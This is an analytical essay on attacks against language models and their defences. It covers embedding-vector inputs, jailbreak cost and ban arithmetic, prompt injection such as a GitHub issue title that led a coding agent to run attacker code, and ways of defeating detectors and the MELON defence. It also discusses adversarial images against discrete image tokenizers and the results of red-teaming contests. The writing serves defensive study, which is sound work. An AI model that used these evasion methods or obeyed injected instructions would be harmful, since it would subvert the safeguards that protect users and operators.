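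Operators can serve open-weight models to other people with a program called vLLM. Its *Prompt Embedding Inputs* describes a setting that operators can switch on to let users send vectors over the network, including vectors that match no token. The server either wraps its chat template around these vectors or accepts a whole prompt from the sender, template included. vLLM warns operators to enable the setting only for trusted users, because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the program. Jailbreaks are another reason for caution, since a remote user could optimise vectors on a downloaded copy of the same model and then send them to the server.

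### Tries, filters and bans

The length of an attack is rarely much of an obstacle. Claude Fable 5.2 accepts up to a million tokens of context, so even the invisible suffixes of more than 3,000 tokens would fit easily. At the listed price of $8 per million input tokens, sending one costs about two and a half cents.

Repeated tries are cheap too. If each try uses 100 input tokens and 200 output tokens, including the model's reasoning, ten thousand tries would cost $8 for input and $80 for output. Since September 2026, Anthropic has also charged for certain refusals that arrive before any output, which were previously free, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. That makes failed tries slightly more expensive but would hardly stop a determined attacker.

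A Best-of-N result at 10,000 tries doesn't translate directly into a risk for a monitored service, because a ban could stop the attacker much sooner. Suppose, for illustration, that each try has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and the provider closes the account after 50 tries. The attacker then succeeds about 5% of the time. With 20 such accounts, the attacker gets 1,000 tries and succeeds about 63% of the time.

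Many people reach Claude through another company's product. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced profiles that let such a company identify which customer sent each request, so Anthropic can restrict that customer instead of the whole company. This helps only where the company supplies the profiles and the attacker can't easily open a new account.

A jailbreak has to get past any filters as well as the model's training. Claude Fable 5.2 runs safety classifiers and returns a category when one declines a request. Developers need the category to handle refusals properly, but attackers can also learn from it.

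How much feedback a filter gives may matter a good deal. Nasr and colleagues ran a search that received a detector's confidence score and verdict after each try. It got prompt injections past three detectors and made the model act on them more than 90% of the time, and it succeeded 71% of the time against a fourth. A bare category is much less informative than a score, so those rates don't estimate how often such an attack would succeed against Claude. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

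They also give their attackers a lot of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how long it takes to break. This is a sensible way to test a defence, but a company estimating next month's abuse also needs to know how many attempts attackers need and how often they get banned.

### Malicious users and malicious third parties

A malicious user wants an answer that the developer has trained the model to withhold. Nobody else has to read the prompt, so it can contain gibberish, odd spelling or large numbers of invisible characters. A malicious third party wants to make an honest user's assistant act against that user, for example by sending an email with instructions for the assistant to forward private messages.

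The third party usually controls much less of the input. Chen and colleagues, who trained the SecPO models, cite an incident in which an attacker opened an issue with a specially crafted title on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A coding agent read the title and ran the attacker's code. The attacker needed only permission to open an issue, not access to the model or an account with the agent's owner.

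In their own threat model, Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the user's request, the harmless part of the data and the chat template, but cannot change any of them. They also assume that the software keeps untrusted text inside its own message. If an attacker types something that looks like a chat marker, the software treats it as ordinary characters, not as the reserved token. This protects the boundary between messages, but the model may still treat the imitation as a real marker.

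Assuming that an attacker knows everything about the target is generous, and that knowledge can noticeably raise the attack's success rate. MELON, a defence for agents, runs the model a second time with a request for a summary in place of the user's request. If the model makes the same tool calls both times, MELON attributes them to the document. Nasr and colleagues broke MELON 76% of the time with a search that used no information about the defence, and 95% of the time when they added details of how it worked. The better attacks included an instruction to behave harmlessly when summarising.

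Attackers also differ in how much feedback they get. A jailbreaker sees every reply, while someone who emails a stranger's assistant may never find out what it did. The SecPO tests involved 800 attempts per task, and many third parties could not learn from that many on the victim's own system. But an attacker who can buy the same agent can practise on that copy first and send the victim only the version that worked.

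Whether an attack must look normal depends on who reads it. A person may notice a strange issue title, but nobody checks every web page that an agent opens. Chen and colleagues leave attacks that use the model's gradients out of their main threat model, partly because perplexity filters can easily catch the unreadable text they produce. In the experiments with adapted attacks, however, GCG kept most of its success against a lenient filter, so "easily" is too strong. A better reason to exclude these attacks is that someone without the model's weights has to rely on attacks transferring from other models, which almost never worked on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

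A provider can also limit the damage from a successful injection, though this may not reduce how often injections succeed. Since October 2026, the web-fetching tool in Anthropic's managed agents opens only addresses that have already appeared in certain parts of the session, such as the user's messages or search results. A hijacked agent therefore can't use that tool to open a new address with stolen data written into it.

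### Why images bring continuous inputs back

A 224 by 224 pixel colour image carries about 1.2 million bits, compared with about 312 for a 20-token suffix. Pixel values are discrete, but the levels are so close together that an attacker can follow a gradient and round at the end with little loss. Rounding optimised embeddings to tokens in the same way rarely works.

An image encoder is a neural network, so an attacker who has the model can use gradients to compute how each pixel affects the reply and adjust all the pixels at once. Carlini and colleagues did this, and their images broke every model they tried. The attacker is still limited to vectors that the encoder can produce from some image.

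A malicious user can submit an image of pure noise, so they don't need to keep the changes small. A third party who plants an image on a web page may want it to look like an ordinary photograph. Without a closed model's weights, both must optimise the image on another model, and jailbreak images have mostly transferred poorly.

### Discrete image tokenizers

Some newer systems turn pictures into tokens from a fixed list, much as a text tokenizer does with words. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* that this does not restore the protection that discreteness gives to text.

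An image tokenizer has an encoder and a codebook, a list of vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$. The encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$, and the tokenizer replaces each one with the nearest entry in the codebook:

$$q_i = \arg\min_k \|h_i - e_k\|_2.$$

Suppose a codebook has two entries, at 0 and 1. A vector at 0.49 becomes 0, and one at 0.51 becomes 1. Most small shifts don't change the token, but a tiny shift near the boundary can.

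The attack avoids the discrete step by working on the vectors just before it. Within a limit on how much each pixel may change, it looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that moves those vectors furthest:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \sum_{i=1}^{T} \|h_i(x+\delta) - h_i(x)\|_2^2.$$

This attack needs only the tokenizer's encoder. The attacker doesn't have to know the correct label, the codebook or anything about the language model that will receive the tokens. On image classifiers, it was often nearly as effective as an attack on the complete system, although it was less effective when the allowed changes were very small.

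The next table gives average accuracy under attacks on the complete systems. For these attacks, Bhagwatkar and colleagues compute gradients as if the discrete step were absent. The limits of 2 and 4 are in pixel levels out of 255, so a person would hardly notice either change. FuseLIP embeds pictures and text together, UniTok is a tokenizer that can also classify pictures, and the last system combines UniTok with Llama 2 to answer questions about pictures.

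| System | Tokenizer | No attack | Limit of 2 | Limit of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuseLIP | Original | 77.3% | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| FuseLIP | Adversarially trained | 72.2% | 55.2% | 38.3% |
| UniTok classifier | Original | 84.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| UniTok classifier | Adversarially trained | 77.8% | 65.1% | 50.1% |
| UniTok with Llama 2 | Original | 66.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| UniTok with Llama 2 | Adversarially trained | 59.1% | 47.1% | 39.4% |

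Text and image inputs differ mainly in how they become tokens. A text tokenizer applies fixed rules to characters, and no gradient runs from its tokens back to the letters. An image tokenizer passes the image, which the attacker controls, through a smooth neural network before producing tokens. The language model still receives only tokens from a finite list, but the attacker can choose among them much more easily with an image.

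Changing tokens isn't enough for an attack to succeed. Even failed attacks on the original tokenizers used in FuseLIP changed about 125 of the 128 tokens. Many different token sequences evidently describe nearly the same picture, so an attacker has to move the vectors far enough to change what they represent.

An attacker can also aim for a particular result. Using only the tokenizer, Bhagwatkar and colleagues changed a photograph of a train until its vectors resembled those of a panda photograph, and the model that joins UniTok to Llama 2 then described a panda. Keeping a language model secret may therefore protect it less than expected if it is built around a published image tokenizer. With access to the whole model, they could also make it output a chosen sentence, such as a request to transfer money to an account. These are individual examples with no reported success rate, and the experiments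 didn't test whether the model would answer harmful requests.

The adversarially trained tokenizers learned to give an attacked image nearly the same vectors as the original. Training changed only the encoder, so a developer can swap it into an existing system without retraining the language model. In the examples shown, the robust tokenizer kept the captions close to the content of the original image.

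The robust versions shown, which Bhagwatkar and colleagues trained with a limit of 8 levels, lost 5 to 8 points of ordinary accuracy. Training with a limit of 16 reduced FuseLIP's ordinary accuracy to 63.5% and improved its accuracy under attack only slightly further. This defence is best suited to photographs that a third party has slightly altered. A malicious user can upload any picture, including one changed far more than the tests cover.

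### How people attack systems

In the GitHub incident, readable text in a public field was enough to take over a real agent. The incident can't show how common such attacks are, because attacks that fail or go undetected are missing from public reports.

Competitions record more attempts under known conditions. For *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues held an online contest in which more than 500 participants tried to inject instructions into defended systems. Participants found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, which marks the untrusted text so the model can tell where it came from, and 178 against a defence that repeats the user's request after that text. Another 69 got past MELON, and 123 got past detectors in the strictest setting. Without the number of failed attempts, these counts don't give success rates or show which defence is weakest.

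People as a group did better than automated search, and Nasr and colleagues see the same pattern in jailbreaks posted on social media. Both samples overrepresent successful attacks, because contestants volunteer, often care about the puzzle and don't risk a ban, and people mostly post jailbreaks that worked. Neither sample shows what an ordinary malicious user tries first or how soon they give up.

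The automated attacks that worked best on these defences also produced readable text. Several published examples look like office notes that present the attacker's task as a routine step the assistant must finish before it can help the user. One jailbreak asks for dangerous information as background for a spy thriller. A filter for improbable text would be unlikely to flag these examples, and a detector that blocked every such note would also block legitimate office notes.

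Nasr and colleagues generally recommend searching over text directly, because they find gradient-guided attacks unreliable on language models. Their gradient attack still succeeded 96% of the time against RPO, a defence that adds an optimised prompt, compared with 98% for their trained attacker model.

A provider's logs would be a better sample of everyday attacks because they include failed ones. Anthropic evidently studies its refusals closely enough to have identified categories with few false positives, such as biology. Even complete logs would miss attacks on downloaded models, which run on the attacker's machine.

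### Whether continuous attacks are irrelevant

Research on continuous attacks may seem irrelevant if people break systems with readable prompts and the main interfaces don't accept vectors. Apruzzese and colleagues raise this objection in the title of their 2022 paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Much of the objection is right for a hosted model that takes only text. Users can't type an embedding attack into it, so a developer who tests only those attacks has not tested what users can do.

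An attacker can use gradients without sending the model a vector. GCG, for example, computes gradients, but its output is a string that anyone can type. Evidence that attackers prefer to write prompts by hand is about how they search for attacks, which may change as the tools improve.

Open-weight models are the clearest exception to the text-only limit, because anyone who downloads the weights can change the embeddings. An embedding attack is quicker than fine-tuning the model until it stops refusing, and developers can use one to see what releasing the weights would expose. For hosted services, image uploads are the more important exception.

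Carlini and colleagues argue that adversarial inputs are worth studying even without an attacker, because researchers may use them to find out what a model can be made to do. Engineers may similarly want to know how a self-driving car behaves in the worst possible conditions, even if they expect nobody to create those conditions on purpose. Some of the alignment researchers the paper cites believe that a sufficiently advanced model could threaten humanity, and for such a model even one failure would be too many.

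This is a good reason to look beyond current attacks, but some continuous tests are more useful than others. The worst case in deployment is the worst string if a model takes only text, or the worst combination of string and image if it also takes images. Testing text or images alone can miss that combination.
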